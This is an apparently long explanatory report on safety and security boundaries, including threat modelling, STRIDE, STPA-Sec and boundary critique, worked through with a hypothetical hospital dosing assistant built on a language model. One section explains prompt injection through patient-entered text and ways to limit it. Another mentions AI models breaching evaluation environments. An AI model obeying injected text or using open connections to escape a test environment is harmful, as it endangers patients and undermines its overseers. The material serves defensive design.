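The main patterns are reuse in a new environment, a mismatch at an interface, treating people as a dependable component, and assuming an environment is closed when it is open. A single accident can fit more than one. Boeing's engineers didn't consider MCAS new, partly because a military tanker already had it, so reuse contributed to that case too. Ariane's main computer misread diagnostic data, so that case also involved an interface mismatch. Because the patterns overlap, they are more useful as questions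 to ask about a system than as categories for sorting accidents.

Writing down an assumption was not enough to protect anyone. In each case, people relied on a substitute for what was on the other side of the boundary. The Ariane project used software models of the guidance units, Boeing used a moving stabilizer without the faulty sensor, the Mars navigators trusted a specification, and Anthropic trusted its understanding of a partner's network. Each substitute contained the false assumption, so checking against it could not have revealed the error.

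The amount of warning also varied. Ariane 5 broke up less than three seconds after its first guidance unit failed, so only a test before launch could have saved it. The Mars navigators had months of warning but didn't report the problem in a way that made others act. The Lion Air aircraft had shown the same fault on its previous flight. Anthropic's first incident was in April, but nobody examined the records closely enough to find it until July.

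### How often do boundary assumptions fail?

We can't answer that question from these cases, because investigators chose them for their bad outcomes. Organisations don't set up boards of inquiry when an assumption turns out to be true, or when it is false but does no harm. The same unprotected variable flew on Ariane 4 without causing a failure. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board noted that reviews in a programme of that size deal successfully with thousands of potential problems.

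Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found breaches in six, or about one in 23,500. This figure can't show how often the environment was open, because an open connection leads to a breach only if a model uses it. It is also weak evidence about other companies. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, "do not establish an industry pattern".

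Hindsight also makes the missing checks look easier than they were. Readers now know which of Ariane 5's seven variables to worry about, but its engineers had to decide where to focus without that knowledge. To estimate how often boundary assumptions fail, researchers would have to choose projects before knowing how they turned out, then list and check every assumption in each, including those that caused no trouble.

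### The same failures in the dosing assistant

Even without a failure rate, the hospital can look for these patterns in the dosing assistant. Suppose its software rounds weights to the nearest kilogram. For a 70 kg adult, the error is at most 0.7%. If the hospital then introduces the assistant on a ward for premature babies, the software would round a 1.6 kg baby's weight to 2 kg, making a dose based on that weight 25% too high. The dose checker could pass the draft because it would use the same rounded weight. Like Ariane's alignment software, the rounding would have worked well for years. The hospital could find the error by running the assistant on records from the new ward before any clinician there uses it.

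The hospital's test copy could also cause harm if someone has connected it to the live prescribing system. The software team deliberately creates orders for dangerous doses to test the dose checker, and one of those orders could reach a real patient's chart, even if the copy is labelled "test system". Before creating any dangerous orders, the team should send a harmless one for a fictional patient and confirm that nothing arrives on the wards or in the pharmacy.

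## Do security trust boundaries coincide with safety boundaries?

The false assumptions described so far were honest mistakes that nobody was trying to exploit. Security engineers have to plan for people who deliberately look for such mistakes. They draw their own boundary, called a trust boundary, wherever data or requests pass between parties with different privileges or levels of trust.

### Drawing a trust boundary

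Threat modelling is a search for ways that someone could abuse a system, ideally carried out before anyone writes the code. Microsoft has had documented methods for it since 1999, according to Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*. The analysts usually begin with a data flow diagram, which shows where information comes from, where it goes and what handles it. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, use these symbols:

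| Element | Symbol | Example from a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Circle | The prescribing system |
| Data store | Two parallel lines | The drug database |
| Data flow | One-way arrow | A test result on its way from the laboratory |
| External entity, or interactor | Rectangle | A clinician |
| Trust boundary | Dotted line | The line between the hospital's network and the internet |

A single computer can contain several trust boundaries. The examples in Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* include the lines between two running programs and between ordinary programs and the core of the operating system. Microsoft's *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling* requires three checks on every data flow that crosses a trust boundary: authentication (who sent the data), authorization (whether the sender is allowed to send it) and validation (whether the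 content is acceptable).

Hernan and colleagues use the example of a company whose salespeople send accounting files from their laptops to a central server, which analyses them and stores the results. Their first diagram doesn't show anyone reading the results. A designer might call the reader out of scope because the customer never mentioned one, but they add the reader because whoever reads the results could also leak them.

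They also replace the laptops and their software with external entities, because an attacker can bypass the company's programs and send the server anything. A threat model of the laptops would treat the server as an external entity. The same boundary therefore appears in both models, and each model treats whatever is on the other side as untrusted.

### Applying STRIDE to a crossing

Once analysts have a diagram, they check it for six kinds of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE. In the original method, they check each external entity for spoofing and repudiation, each flow and store for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and each process for all six. Shostack (2008) recommends checking at least every element that touches a trust boundary. In 2014, Microsoft changed its threat modelling tool to generate threats for each interaction instead of each element.

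The table applies the six categories to the link between the hospital's software and the model provider's computers.

| Threat | Property at risk | Example | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Another computer poses as the provider and returns drafts | The software verifies the provider's identity |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes a patient's weight on its way to the model | The connection detects altered messages |
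| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | The provider denies that its model wrote a particular draft | Both organisations keep logs that neither can quietly change |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A stranger reads patients' details | The software encrypts requests and leaves out names |
| Denial of service | Availability | Someone floods the provider's computers, and drafts stop arriving | Clinicians write orders themselves |
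| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A reply makes the prescribing system do more than display a draft | The software accepts only a drug, dose, route and frequency |

This list omits the hospital's main worry, that the model will draft twice the right dose in response to a correct request from an honest clinician. STRIDE can also miss security problems. Microsoft recommends it for beginners but warns that it can't replace thinking like an attacker, which includes asking what happens if the security controls fail.

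### How the two kinds of boundary differ

A safety boundary defines what the engineers analyse and who is responsible for it, while a trust boundary marks a place where whatever crosses it must be checked. A safety analysis normally has one boundary at a time, but a threat model of the same system may have a dozen, most of them between parts that the safety team put on the same side of the safety boundary.

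The two fields also treat rare events differently. An engineer might ignore a flaw that has a one-in-a-billion chance of mattering in normal use, but Hernan and colleagues point out that an attacker can create the conditions that trigger it. The exposure scale in ISO 26262 is therefore a poor guide to attacks, since someone who wants to cause a crash can wait for the right situation. Leveson's worst-case assumption carries over better because it doesn't depend on how often the worst case occurs.

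Security engineers disagree about what a trust boundary is. Threat Modeling Connect's *What's your definition of 'trust boundary'?* reports a survey in which 64% of respondents defined it as a group of things that share the same level of trust, which is an area rather than a line. Adam Shostack, who co-wrote the sales example, shortened "trust boundary" to "boundary" in the new edition of his textbook because some learners got stuck on what "trust" meant. In *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he observes that people use "boundary" for three things: a location, the policy that should apply there, and the technology that enforces the policy. A diagram shows only the location, so a boundary drawn on it may have no policy or enforcing technology. Shostack also attributes OpenAI's Hugging Face incident partly to a failure to consider how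 to make boundaries work.

### The Common Criteria

Security's closest equivalent to a safety engineer's system definition is the "target of evaluation" in the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The target may be a product, part of one or several together. Under Common Criteria (2022), everything outside the target's boundary, including any other parts of the same product, belongs to its operational environment. A company must not present an evaluation of one part as an evaluation of the whole. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), which replaced the 2022 edition of the matching ISO standard in May, keeps the clauses on boundaries, environment and assumptions.

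Developers state their assumptions about the environment, for instance that trained staff will operate the product or that nobody will connect it to an untrusted network. Evaluators accept these assumptions without testing them, although they may reject unrealistic ones. Developers can't make assumptions about how the target itself behaves, because that is what the evaluators check.

This rule is stricter than Goal Structuring Notation, in which an author can attach an assumption to any claim. The hospital assumed in its safety argument that the model answering requests was the version it had tested. If the model is part of the target, the Common Criteria would require the hospital to show this rather than assume it.

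The hospital could avoid this by moving the model outside the boundary. When evaluators can't get the evidence they need about another company's component, the standard puts the component in the environment, with a stated objective that it works as intended. An evaluation of the dosing assistant could then cover the dose checker and the prescribing system while assuming that the model works as intended. A careful reader of the document would see that the model had been left out, but the evaluation would provide no evidence about the model, which is the part most in doubt.

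Security and safety also differ in the harms they cover. The Common Criteria cover the protection of assets, mainly information, from disclosure, alteration and loss of use. A patient's injury counts only as a consequence of one of these harms.

### Accidents and attacks

Engineers often say that safety is about accidents and security is about attacks, but some use "safety" for the danger a system poses to its surroundings and "security" for the danger its surroundings pose to it. The Common Criteria, a security standard, include accidents and honest mistakes among their threats.

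To sort out these meanings, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, separate two questions: whether a risk arises in the system or its environment, and whether it is malicious or accidental. The initials of those four words give the framework its name. These are examples for the dosing assistant, with the boundary around the software:

| | Accidental | Malicious |
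|---|---|---|
| Arises in the system | The dose checker has an out-of-date limit for a drug | A program hidden in the dose checker raises a limit |
| Arises in the environment | The laboratory mixes up two samples | Someone steals a clinician's password and approves an order |

Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet used the framework to compare definitions from electricity grids, nuclear power and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. At the hospital, two teams could use it to find a cell that each expects the other to handle.

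Whether a threat comes from inside or outside a system depends on where the boundary is. A clinician who deliberately approves a lethal dose is an external threat if the boundary is around the software, and an internal one if it is around the ward. Moving the boundary doesn't change whether the act was malicious, but a hospital that counts clinicians as part of its system may be slower to ask what a dishonest one could do.

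### STPA-Sec

Fleming observes in *Introduction to STPA-Sec* that cybersecurity has traditionally concentrated on pure IT systems rather than systems that can change the physical world. STPA-Sec extends STPA to attacks on both kinds of system. Analysts define the losses, hazards, control structure and unsafe control actions as they would in STPA, but when they write the loss scenarios in the last step, they include deliberate causes as well as accidental ones.

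The argument for starting a security analysis from losses rather than attackers is that an organisation has little control over who attacks it but can change its own design. It also takes less time to agree on a few unacceptable losses than to list every possible attacker. An analysis that starts from attackers can easily become a plan for guarding the network, when the aim was, for example, to keep patients safe.

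In the earlier example, a clinician approves too high a dose because the approval screen shows yesterday's kidney result. STPA-Sec adds a scenario in which someone alters the result in the patient's file. The clinician has the same false belief and approves the same dose, so both scenarios belong under one unsafe control action.

Intent makes no difference to the loss, but it can change which safeguard works. Checking the patient's file again at the moment of approval solves the first problem, but in the second the software would fetch the altered result again. The hospital would need a way to confirm that the result in the file is the one the laboratory sent.

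STPA-Sec also has a weakness because its control structure at first leaves out the equipment that carries commands and feedback, where an intruder is likely to get in. Analysts can add this equipment when they write the scenarios, but a data flow diagram would prompt them to consider it from the start.

### The trust boundaries of the dosing assistant

Suppose patients can describe their allergies on an online form before they are admitted, and their answers go into the allergy field of their files as free text. The table compares the main trust boundaries with the safety boundary around the model and the hospital software.

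| Crossing | Why trust changes | Position relative to the safety boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician to prescribing system | Someone else may be using her login | On it |
| Laboratory's computer to patient's file | The laboratory controls its own computer | On it |
| Online form to patient's file | The author isn't a member of staff | On it |
| Patient's file to the request for a draft | The file contains outsiders' words, and the request also contains the hospital's instructions | Inside it |
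| Hospital software to the model, and back | Another company runs the model | Inside it |
| Software team to the dose checker's limits | Only pharmacists should be able to change a limit | Inside it |

Three of the six trust boundaries coincide with the safety boundary. Putting the model inside the safety boundary doesn't give the hospital any reason to trust the model's replies. Harm occurs when a nurse gives a patient the medicine, but no data crosses a boundary at that moment, so it doesn't appear in the threat model.

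### Instructions and data inside a language model

The crossing from the patient's file to the request is the hardest to protect. The software sends the model a single text containing the hospital's standing instructions, which the hospital means as commands, and the patient's details, which it means as information. If the model treats words in the patient's details as a command, security engineers call it prompt injection.

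A similar problem, SQL injection, has affected databases for nearly 30 years. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and carelessly written software ran them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against relying on the comparison. A database handles commands and data differently, so programmers can mark input as data and the database will never run it. A language model has no such distinction. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens it has received.

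Developers can train a model to prioritize their instructions, and they can mark which parts of a request are data or try to detect suspicious text. According to David C, such methods can make an attack harder, but they add a distinction between instructions and data that isn't built into the technology, and prompt injection may never be fully preventable. In Shostack's terms, the request has a location where instructions end and data begin, and a policy for what should happen there, but nothing reliably enforces that policy.

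Text written without hostile intent can also mislead the model. An old letter from a family doctor might ask a specialist to double the dose of a drug, and the patient might copy that request into the form. A person would see that it was out of date and meant for someone else, but the model might act on it. In the SEMA table, this is an accident that arises in the environment. A security team that tests only hostile text could miss it, and so could a safety team that tests only wrong numbers.

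### Limiting the consequences

David C recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its special privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but they should assume that a language model can still be confused, and use conventional software to limit what it can do. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

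He cites two 2025 papers on such designs, one by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, and one by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that describes different architectures for different situations. He also repeats a simple rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

A patient is allowed to report an allergy but not to order medicine. Under this rule, a model that has read the patient's own words shouldn't be able to order medicine either. The assistant as described complies because a clinician must approve every draft. If the hospital let repeat orders for paracetamol go straight to the nurse's chart, it would break the rule for any patient who had filled in the form.

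A tired clinician is a weak safeguard, so the hospital could also keep patients' words out of the request that produces the draft. A separate request would ask the model to match the text on the form to a fixed list of allergies. The software would reject any answer not on the list and pass only the listed names to the drafting request. Whatever the form said, the worst result would be a wrong or missing allergy. That could still kill someone, so a nurse would have to confirm the patient's allergies with them, but checking a few words this way is much easier than spotting a subtle error in an order.

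This design reduces the damage but doesn't make the model better at telling commands from data. It works only because the assistant's task is narrow. A tool that had to answer any question about a patient's letters couldn't reduce them to a list.

### When to draw both maps

A hospital needs to map both trust boundaries and safety boundaries whenever information from someone it doesn't fully trust can affect what happens to a patient, as it can with the dosing assistant. It doesn't need a map of trust boundaries for a mechanical valve with no data connection, and it hardly needs a hazard analysis for a website that only publishes visiting hours.

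The safety map alone would not show the stolen password, the altered kidney result or the leak of patients' details, which isn't a safety matter under some definitions of harm. With only this map, the hospital could also trust its two safeguards too much. The model and the dose checker both use the weight in the patient's file, so one person who changes that weight can defeat both. The trust map alone would not show the ordinary dosing error or the result that arrives while the clinician is away.

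The teams can start from the same list of parts and interfaces, then mark every trust boundary crossed by a value that a dose depends on. They should also add anyone whose words reach the model to the STPA control structure. The hospital never gave patients authority over the draft writer, but if the model may obey what patients type, the analysts need to draw their input as a control action.

A new connection between systems is a good reason to redraw the maps of both trust and safety boundaries. Hernan and colleagues note that threats often appear only when someone joins systems, because this breaks assumptions that each system relied on. The online form, for example, lets people outside the hospital write part of the request, even though the model and the checker stay the same.

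The teams also need to compare their remedies, since a control that improves security can create a hazard. A common security principle is to refuse access when a check fails. That is harmless when the software can't verify the provider's identity, because clinicians can write the orders themselves. But if the prescribing system locks out a clinician who mistypes her password three times during an emergency, the patient may miss a dose. The hospital could let her in with a colleague's confirmation and review the record afterwards, an option that a security team working alone might have rejected.

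## Who decides where the boundary goes, and who is left outside it?

Safety and security teams can map a system thoroughly and still leave people out, because someone has already decided what the system is for and whose harm counts. In defence projects the contract determines much of this, and engineers who follow Leveson's rule draw the boundary around what designers can control. Writers in another tradition, which began in management science and social planning, treat every boundary as a value judgement. They ask who made it, whom it serves, and how the people it leaves out can object.

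### Churchman's test for the environment

The tradition owes a great deal to C. West Churchman, an American philosopher and management scientist. In *The systems approach*, Churchman (1968) proposed two questions about anything that might belong to a system's environment: "Does it matter to my objectives?" and "Can I do anything about it?" If it matters, it is part of the system when I can change it and part of the environment when I can't. If it doesn't matter, I can ignore it.

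The dosing assistant's model would belong to the environment under the question about control, since the hospital can't change it. The hospital put the model inside the system because the assistant can't do its job without it. But the question about objectives has more effect on who gets noticed. Suppose a patient can't swallow tablets. If the hospital's objective is to save clinicians' time, this difficulty has no bearing on the objective and so belongs to neither the system nor the environment, but it matters a great deal if the objective is for patients to get the medicine they need.

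In 1971, Churchman explicitly included the people behind the objectives in a list of nine conditions that a purposeful system must meet. The Open University's teaching material summarises these conditions, which include a client whose interests the system serves, a measure of performance, and a decision-maker who can change how the parts perform.

### Checkland's models of one situation

Peter Checkland, a British systems thinker, developed soft systems methodology for situations in which people disagree about what the problem is. Its users write several root definitions rather than looking for one correct description of a system. Each root definition is a sentence stating what a system does, how and why, from one point of view. Users check each definition against the CATWOE checklist: customers, actors, transformation, worldview, owner and environment.

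Here are two root definitions that people at the hospital might write for the dosing assistant.

| | Managers' version | Pharmacists' version |
|---|---|---|
| Root definition | A system to shorten ordering by drafting orders automatically, so that wards can treat more patients | A system to prevent harmful orders by drafting them from current patient details, so that fewer patients get hurt |
| Customers (who gains or loses) | Clinicians | Patients |
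| Actors (who does the work) | Software team, clinicians | Pharmacists, clinicians, nurses |
| Transformation (what changes) | A request becomes a draft within seconds | A patient's details become a suitable order |
| Worldview (why this makes sense) | Typing wastes clinicians' time | Wrong orders are the main problem |
| Owner (who could stop it) | Hospital managers | Hospital managers |
| Environment (what it must accept) | The staffing budget, the provider's terms | The provider's terms, the managers' timetable |

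The users turn each definition into a model of the activities such a system would need. The pharmacists' model includes weighing patients regularly, but the managers' doesn't. The users then compare both models with what happens on the wards and discuss which changes would be desirable and feasible. If half the patients haven't been weighed this month, the comparison will show it, even though weighing is outside the software the hospital set out to build.

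Checkland's soft systems method keeps several systems of interest in view while people argue about the purpose, whereas an engineering project normally ends up with one agreed system. The method's seven steps are otherwise similar to those of ordinary systems engineering, since engineers also study a problem, model it and compare options. *Checkland and Soft Systems*, a page on Graham Berrisford's website, calls the differences between the two sets of steps mostly cosmetic.

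Ulrich and Reynolds (2010) raise a more serious objection in *Critical systems heuristics*. Checkland's users test their models against the situation as they perceive it, but that perception is already selective. If managers call the meeting and only staff attend, the group may produce six worldviews, none of them a patient's, and comparing the models with the perceived situation will not reveal the omission.

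### Ulrich's twelve questions

Werner Ulrich, a Swiss social scientist, set out his alternative, critical systems heuristics, in a 1983 book, *Critical Heuristics of Social Planning*. It provides twelve questions for examining the assumptions behind a plan. Ulrich calls this examination boundary critique. The table paraphrases the questions.

| Group | Who? | What is at stake for them? | What is hard to settle? |
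|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who benefits? | What is the purpose? | What counts as an improvement? |
| Control | Who decides? | What resources do they control? | What is outside their control? |
| Knowledge | Who counts as an expert? | What knowledge counts? | What do people treat as a guarantee of success? |
| Legitimacy | Who speaks for people affected but not involved? | How can those people free themselves from the planners' assumptions? | How do people reconcile different worldviews? |

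Users ask each question twice, once about what is and once about what ought to be. The answers often differ. In *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics*, Ulrich (2022) treats each difference as a sign of an unresolved boundary issue. Ulrich and Reynolds find that groups usually do better if they start with what ought to be, because people share hopes more easily than criticisms.

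Churchman asked what the decision-maker can't control, which is a question of fact. With the "ought" form, Ulrich also asks what the decision-maker *shouldn't* control. Hospital managers could choose the pharmacists who judge the assistant's test results and replace any who were too strict, so those pharmacists are part of the managers' system under Churchman's test. Ulrich and Reynolds would want at least some expertise to stay outside it, so that the people in charge remain accountable.

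Nine of the questions deal with people involved in the plan, and the last three with people who are affected by it but have no part in it. In *A Mini-Primer of Boundary Critique*, Ulrich (2018) therefore looks beyond the system that planners care about to a wider "context of application", which includes every effect on third parties. For the dosing assistant, the patient is the obvious example, because the patient takes the medicine but was outside all three boundaries the hospital considered.

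### Challenging an expert with a question

Ulrich argues in *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)* that no amount of expertise can prove a boundary is the right one, because the choice depends partly on whose concerns ought to count. Experts know more than lay people about facts, but the two are equals on that question. Patients, for example, usually can't argue with a pharmacist about doses, but they can argue about whose concerns ought to count.

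Ulrich's example is a plan to introduce a new farming method in a poor region of Guyana. A villager who tried to predict its effects would lose the argument to the specialists. But the villager can ask who in the region has the means and skills to use the method, and whether the plan will serve only those people. The villager doesn't have to prove anything to ask this, and the question shows everyone listening that calling the plan an "improvement" depends on whose lives the planners chose to look at. The planners then have to defend that choice or change it.

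The hospital might claim that the dosing assistant is safe for the adult wards. A man who has been paralysed for twenty years could ask how many people like him were in the tests, even if he knows nothing about antibiotics or language models. If there were none, the hospital can no longer make the claim about all adults without qualification, although the claim hasn't been shown to be wrong.

### Four questions for the dosing assistant

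The next table applies one question from each group to the assistant. The "is" answers describe the hospital's project so far, with managers in charge, and the "ought" answers are ones a patients' group might give.

| Question | What is the case? | What ought to be the case? |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an improvement? | Clinicians save time, and nearly all test drafts are suitable | Drafts are suitable for each group of patients, including the smallest |
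| Who can change that measure? | Hospital managers | Managers, with the agreement of pharmacists and patients' representatives |
| What do people treat as a guarantee? | Tests on 400 past cases, and the clinician's approval | Tests that include unusual patients, and evidence that clinicians catch mistakes |
| Who speaks for patients? | Clinicians, if they think of it | Someone independent of the project, who sees the hazard list before the assistant goes into use |

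The left-hand answers can miss a risk in cases like the paralysed man's question. Laboratories usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Someone with very little muscle produces little creatinine, so the estimate can look normal even when the kidneys are working badly. The model receives the normal-looking result and drafts a normal dose, which may be too high.

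Suppose 8 of the hospital's 400 test cases are patients with very little muscle. The model drafts suitable doses in 388 of the other 392 cases, but in only 4 of these 8:

- other patients: 388 ÷ 392 = 99%
- patients with very little muscle: 4 ÷ 8 = 50%
- all patients: 392 ÷ 400 = 98%

A manager who sees only the last figure has no reason to worry. The true position could be worse. If the pharmacists relied on the same misleading estimates when they agreed on the right orders, the tests would count some overdoses as correct.

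The hazard analysis could miss this too. When the hospital drew its boundary around the software, one hazard was a draft with a dose above the drug database's limit for the patient. The paralysed man's dose is within the limit for the kidney result in his file, so it would not count as that hazard. The analysts could have found the problem by asking how that result might be wrong, as STPA would encourage them to do, but they would first need to think of him.

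### Midgley and the margins

Gerald Midgley, who built on Churchman and Ulrich, studied what happens to people and issues that fall between two boundaries. When one group draws a narrow boundary and another draws a wider one around it, whatever lies between the two is marginal. *Systemic Intervention* (Midgley, 2000) defines boundaries as "social and personal constructs" that limit what knowledge an analysis treats as relevant.

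In the theory that *Stretching the Concept of Boundary* summarises, stakeholders value some concerns at the margin and devalue others, which gives them a "sacred or profane status". People use a sacred concern to argue for the wider boundary, and they can dismiss a profane one to keep the narrow boundary. Habits and ceremonies then reinforce that status.

Children and the eight adults with very little muscle are both at the margin of the dosing assistant's use. The hospital treats children as needing special protection, so its software blocks any request for a patient under 18. The eight adults might get no such protection. A software team could call their cases "outliers" and delete them from the test set because they worsen the results. A monthly report with one accuracy figure for the whole hospital would then not show how well the assistant works for these patients, even though nobody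 had decided that their safety mattered less.

Midgley's *Ecology and the Poverty of Humanism* (1994) applies the idea to nature. If analysts always draw the boundary around human beings, whatever lies outside it becomes profane and open to abuse. Defence Standard 00-056 draws such a boundary, since it covers environmental damage only when the damage creates a risk to life. The standard can still serve its purpose, but someone else has to consider the environmental damage it leaves out.

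### When does the questioning stop?

One difficulty with boundary critique is that it has no natural end, because there will always be another group to consider. Ulrich and Reynolds warn that changing one answer may require changing all the others. If the hospital decides that paralysed patients count, it may need a new measure of success. That measure would call for different experts, and someone else controls the money to pay them.

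Churchman wanted planners to keep "sweeping in" more of the world, which Ulrich called a heroic and never-ending enterprise. Ulrich's more modest aim is for planners to say openly what they have left out and limit their claims accordingly. In *Critically Systemic Discourse* (2001), he accepts that "at some point argumentation has to end and practical action has to begin". A legitimate decision-making process, rather than the method, has to determine when that happens.

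This division of labour is fair, but it helps only an organisation that has such a process. The hospital would have to name the people who make the final decision, set a date, and publish the list of patients for whom it has too little evidence. Supporters of critique still debate how far it should go. Smith and Midgley open a 2024 paper with the dilemma of how much critique should aim at far-reaching change.

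### What if nobody has to answer?

People with power can also ignore the questions. A reader raised this in the comments on Ulrich's 2022 post, and Ulrich conceded that such people tend to be persuaded only by the consequences they would face for doing nothing, and that publicity can make those consequences worse. He designed one use of the questions for challenging opponents who won't examine their own assumptions, but even this use requires an audience.

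So the criticism is right when the questions are used alone, because managers can thank the paralysed man for his contribution and proceed as planned. That would be harder if the hospital's board refused to approve the assistant until he had received a written answer.

The wording of the questions is another obstacle. People interviewed by one commenter for a master's project liked the idea but found the questions wordy and inaccessible. Ulrich replied that most people can manage with a short version. naturalsciences.ch, a Swiss science site that teaches the questions as a dialogue between experts and non-experts, also warns that terms such as "witness" and "guarantor" may be hard to understand, and advises preparing concrete questions about the plan under discussion.

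### Turning an answer into a requirement

Engineers object instead that "Who ought to speak for patients?" isn't a requirement, because no test can show that a system meets it. Ulrich doesn't claim otherwise. He describes boundary critique as more an attitude than a technique, and says it is most useful in combination with other methods.

The paralysed man's question shows how the combination could work. His question leads the hospital to add a hazard: the assistant shows a draft based on a kidney estimate that is unreliable for the patient. Engineers can then write a requirement for drugs that leave the body through the kidneys. If the patient's file records paralysis, an amputation or severe underweight, the software must block the draft until a pharmacist confirms the kidney result by another method. A tester can check this in an afternoon with a dozen fictional patients.

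Ulrich (2001) reviews a 1989 paper by Nissen, who wanted information systems to qualify the information they give and suggest questions users could ask about the context. For instance, the approval screen could show the clinician that the hospital tested the assistant on only eight patients like this one, which is also easy to verify.

Other answers are harder to turn into something an auditor can check. If patients' representatives ought to share control over the measure of success, an auditor can confirm that they attended the meetings and signed the minutes, but will find it much harder to tell whether anyone listened to them.

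### What changed in Botswana and Guyana

Ulrich and Reynolds describe two applications in detail, both about land and neither involving AI. In the 1990s Reynolds used the twelve questions to evaluate three projects in Botswana that were meant to give rural people more say in planning. He first wrote down what he thought such a project should be, measuring improvement by less rural poverty and healthier natural resources. He then interviewed 78 people connected with the projects to find out what was happening.

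The projects measured other things. One counted participants and the self-help schemes they started, another counted community projects, and the third used economic measures such as agricultural output. Reynolds asked whether high attendance was distracting people from the fencing of communal land, which earlier data had linked to rural poverty. Project staff commented on his interim reports, and more than 50 people discussed the findings at a seminar. Ulrich and Reynolds report a good deal of discussion but no change in land policy or in how the projects measured success. They also acknowledge that Reynolds mostly did the critique himself, which left one expert largely in charge of a method meant to open experts' boundary choices to question.

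The project in Guyana tried to let the people affected use the questions themselves. Over 18 months, researchers developed mapping software and a course for Makushi Amerindians, whose wetlands were under pressure from logging, mining and fishing. Participants at first understood the questions in very different ways, and did better when the researchers linked the questions to a purpose, such as describing a vision for the wetlands. The 18 people who tried the questions about legitimacy gave few answers, partly because the elders hold authority in the villages.

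Ulrich and Reynolds report that the questions shifted the project's focus from the software to whose concerns should shape the maps. The Makushi participated less than the researchers had hoped, and the project ended before they had finished the course, although a later management plan for the wetlands reused some of the material. Both accounts come from people who developed or promoted the method, and neither project had a comparison group. They are therefore better evidence that the questions can change what people discuss than that the questions change what gets built.

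## How can safety requirements be allocated to a general-purpose component?

Once a concern has become a requirement on the whole system, engineers allocate it, which means they divide it among the system's elements so that the system meets the requirement if every element meets its share. Under Defence Standard 00-056, the UK Ministry of Defence expects contractors to write down each share as a separate requirement and trace it to its source. If an element exists to provide safety, as the dose checker does, its share must also state how often it may fail or how rigorously its makers must develop it.

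### A target for the dosing assistant

Suppose the hospital decides that at most 1 in 100,000 of the assistant's drafts may become a harmful order. At 300 drafts a day, that allows about one harmful order a year. To keep things simple, the hospital counts every wrong draft that a clinician approves as harmful. It then gives each part a share:

- The model may get at most 1 draft in 200 wrong.
- The dose checker may miss at most 1 wrong draft in 50.
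- The clinician may miss at most 1 in 20 of the wrong drafts that the checker passes.

A harmful order needs all three to fail on the same draft. Let M mean that the model makes an error, C that the checker misses it, and H that the clinician misses it too. Then

P(harmful order) = P(M) × P(C | M) × P(H | M and C),

where the vertical bar means "given that". With the hospital's figures, this comes to 1/200 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1/200,000, which is half the permitted rate.

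The last factor is easy to get wrong. The hospital might have measured the clinicians' 1 in 20 in an exercise without the dose checker. Using that figure here assumes that the clinicians' misses are independent of the checker's. They may well not be, because clinicians may look less closely at a draft that a program has already approved, and the errors that get past the checker may be the subtle ones.

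| Situation | Model errs | Checker misses | Clinician misses | Harmful orders | Target met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The misses are independent | 1 in 200 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200,000 | Yes |
| The clinician relies on the checker | 1 in 200 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 40,000 | No |
| An update makes the model worse | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50,000 | No |
| Both | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 10,000 | No |

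If clinicians rely on the checker, the system can miss its target even though every part passes its own test. An update that makes the model worse leaves the hospital's own parts working as well as before, but the model no longer meets its share of the target.

Allocation is still useful because testing the whole system directly is impractical. As a rule of thumb, *n* tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate of 1 in 100,000, the hospital would need about 300,000 drafts without a harmful order, or almost three years of use. To test the shares separately, it needs about 600 drafts for the model, 150 wrong drafts for the checker and 60 for the clinicians, again without a failure. The 400 past cases in its safety argument would be too few to test the model, even if the model got them all right. The hospital can also deal with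 the problem of independence, without giving the clinicians more drafts, by choosing 60 wrong drafts that the checker has passed.

### Splitting an integrity level

Probabilities suit parts that fail at random, but a design fault in a program causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur. For software, carmakers therefore allocate the integrity levels of ISO 26262, which determine how rigorously engineers must work. Through what the standard calls decomposition, they can split a requirement between two elements and give one or both a lower level. The two levels must add up to the original, counting ordinary quality management (QM) as 0 and levels A to D as 1 to 4. A level D requirement can become B + B, C + A or D + QM.

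The two elements must be sufficiently independent, for the same reason that the hospital can multiply its miss rates only if the misses are independent. The D + QM split is important for general-purpose components because it lets a carmaker use an ordinary part for the main job, as long as another part can meet the safety requirement alone.

### Components built for no particular system

The process described so far assumes engineers can give a supplier requirements before it builds anything. Many suppliers build first and find customers later, so the standards have other arrangements for them.

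| Arrangement | Standard | Who writes the component's safety requirements? | What must the integrator do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety element out of context | ISO 26262, cars | The supplier, by assuming a use | Check that the assumptions hold in the actual vehicle |
| Compliant item | IEC 61508, general | The supplier, for the functions it makes claims about | Follow the safety manual |
| Application conditions | EN 50129, railway signalling | The supplier, with conditions on use | Meet each condition or pass it on |
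| Software of unknown provenance | IEC 62304, medical devices | The device manufacturer | Specify, identify and monitor the software |

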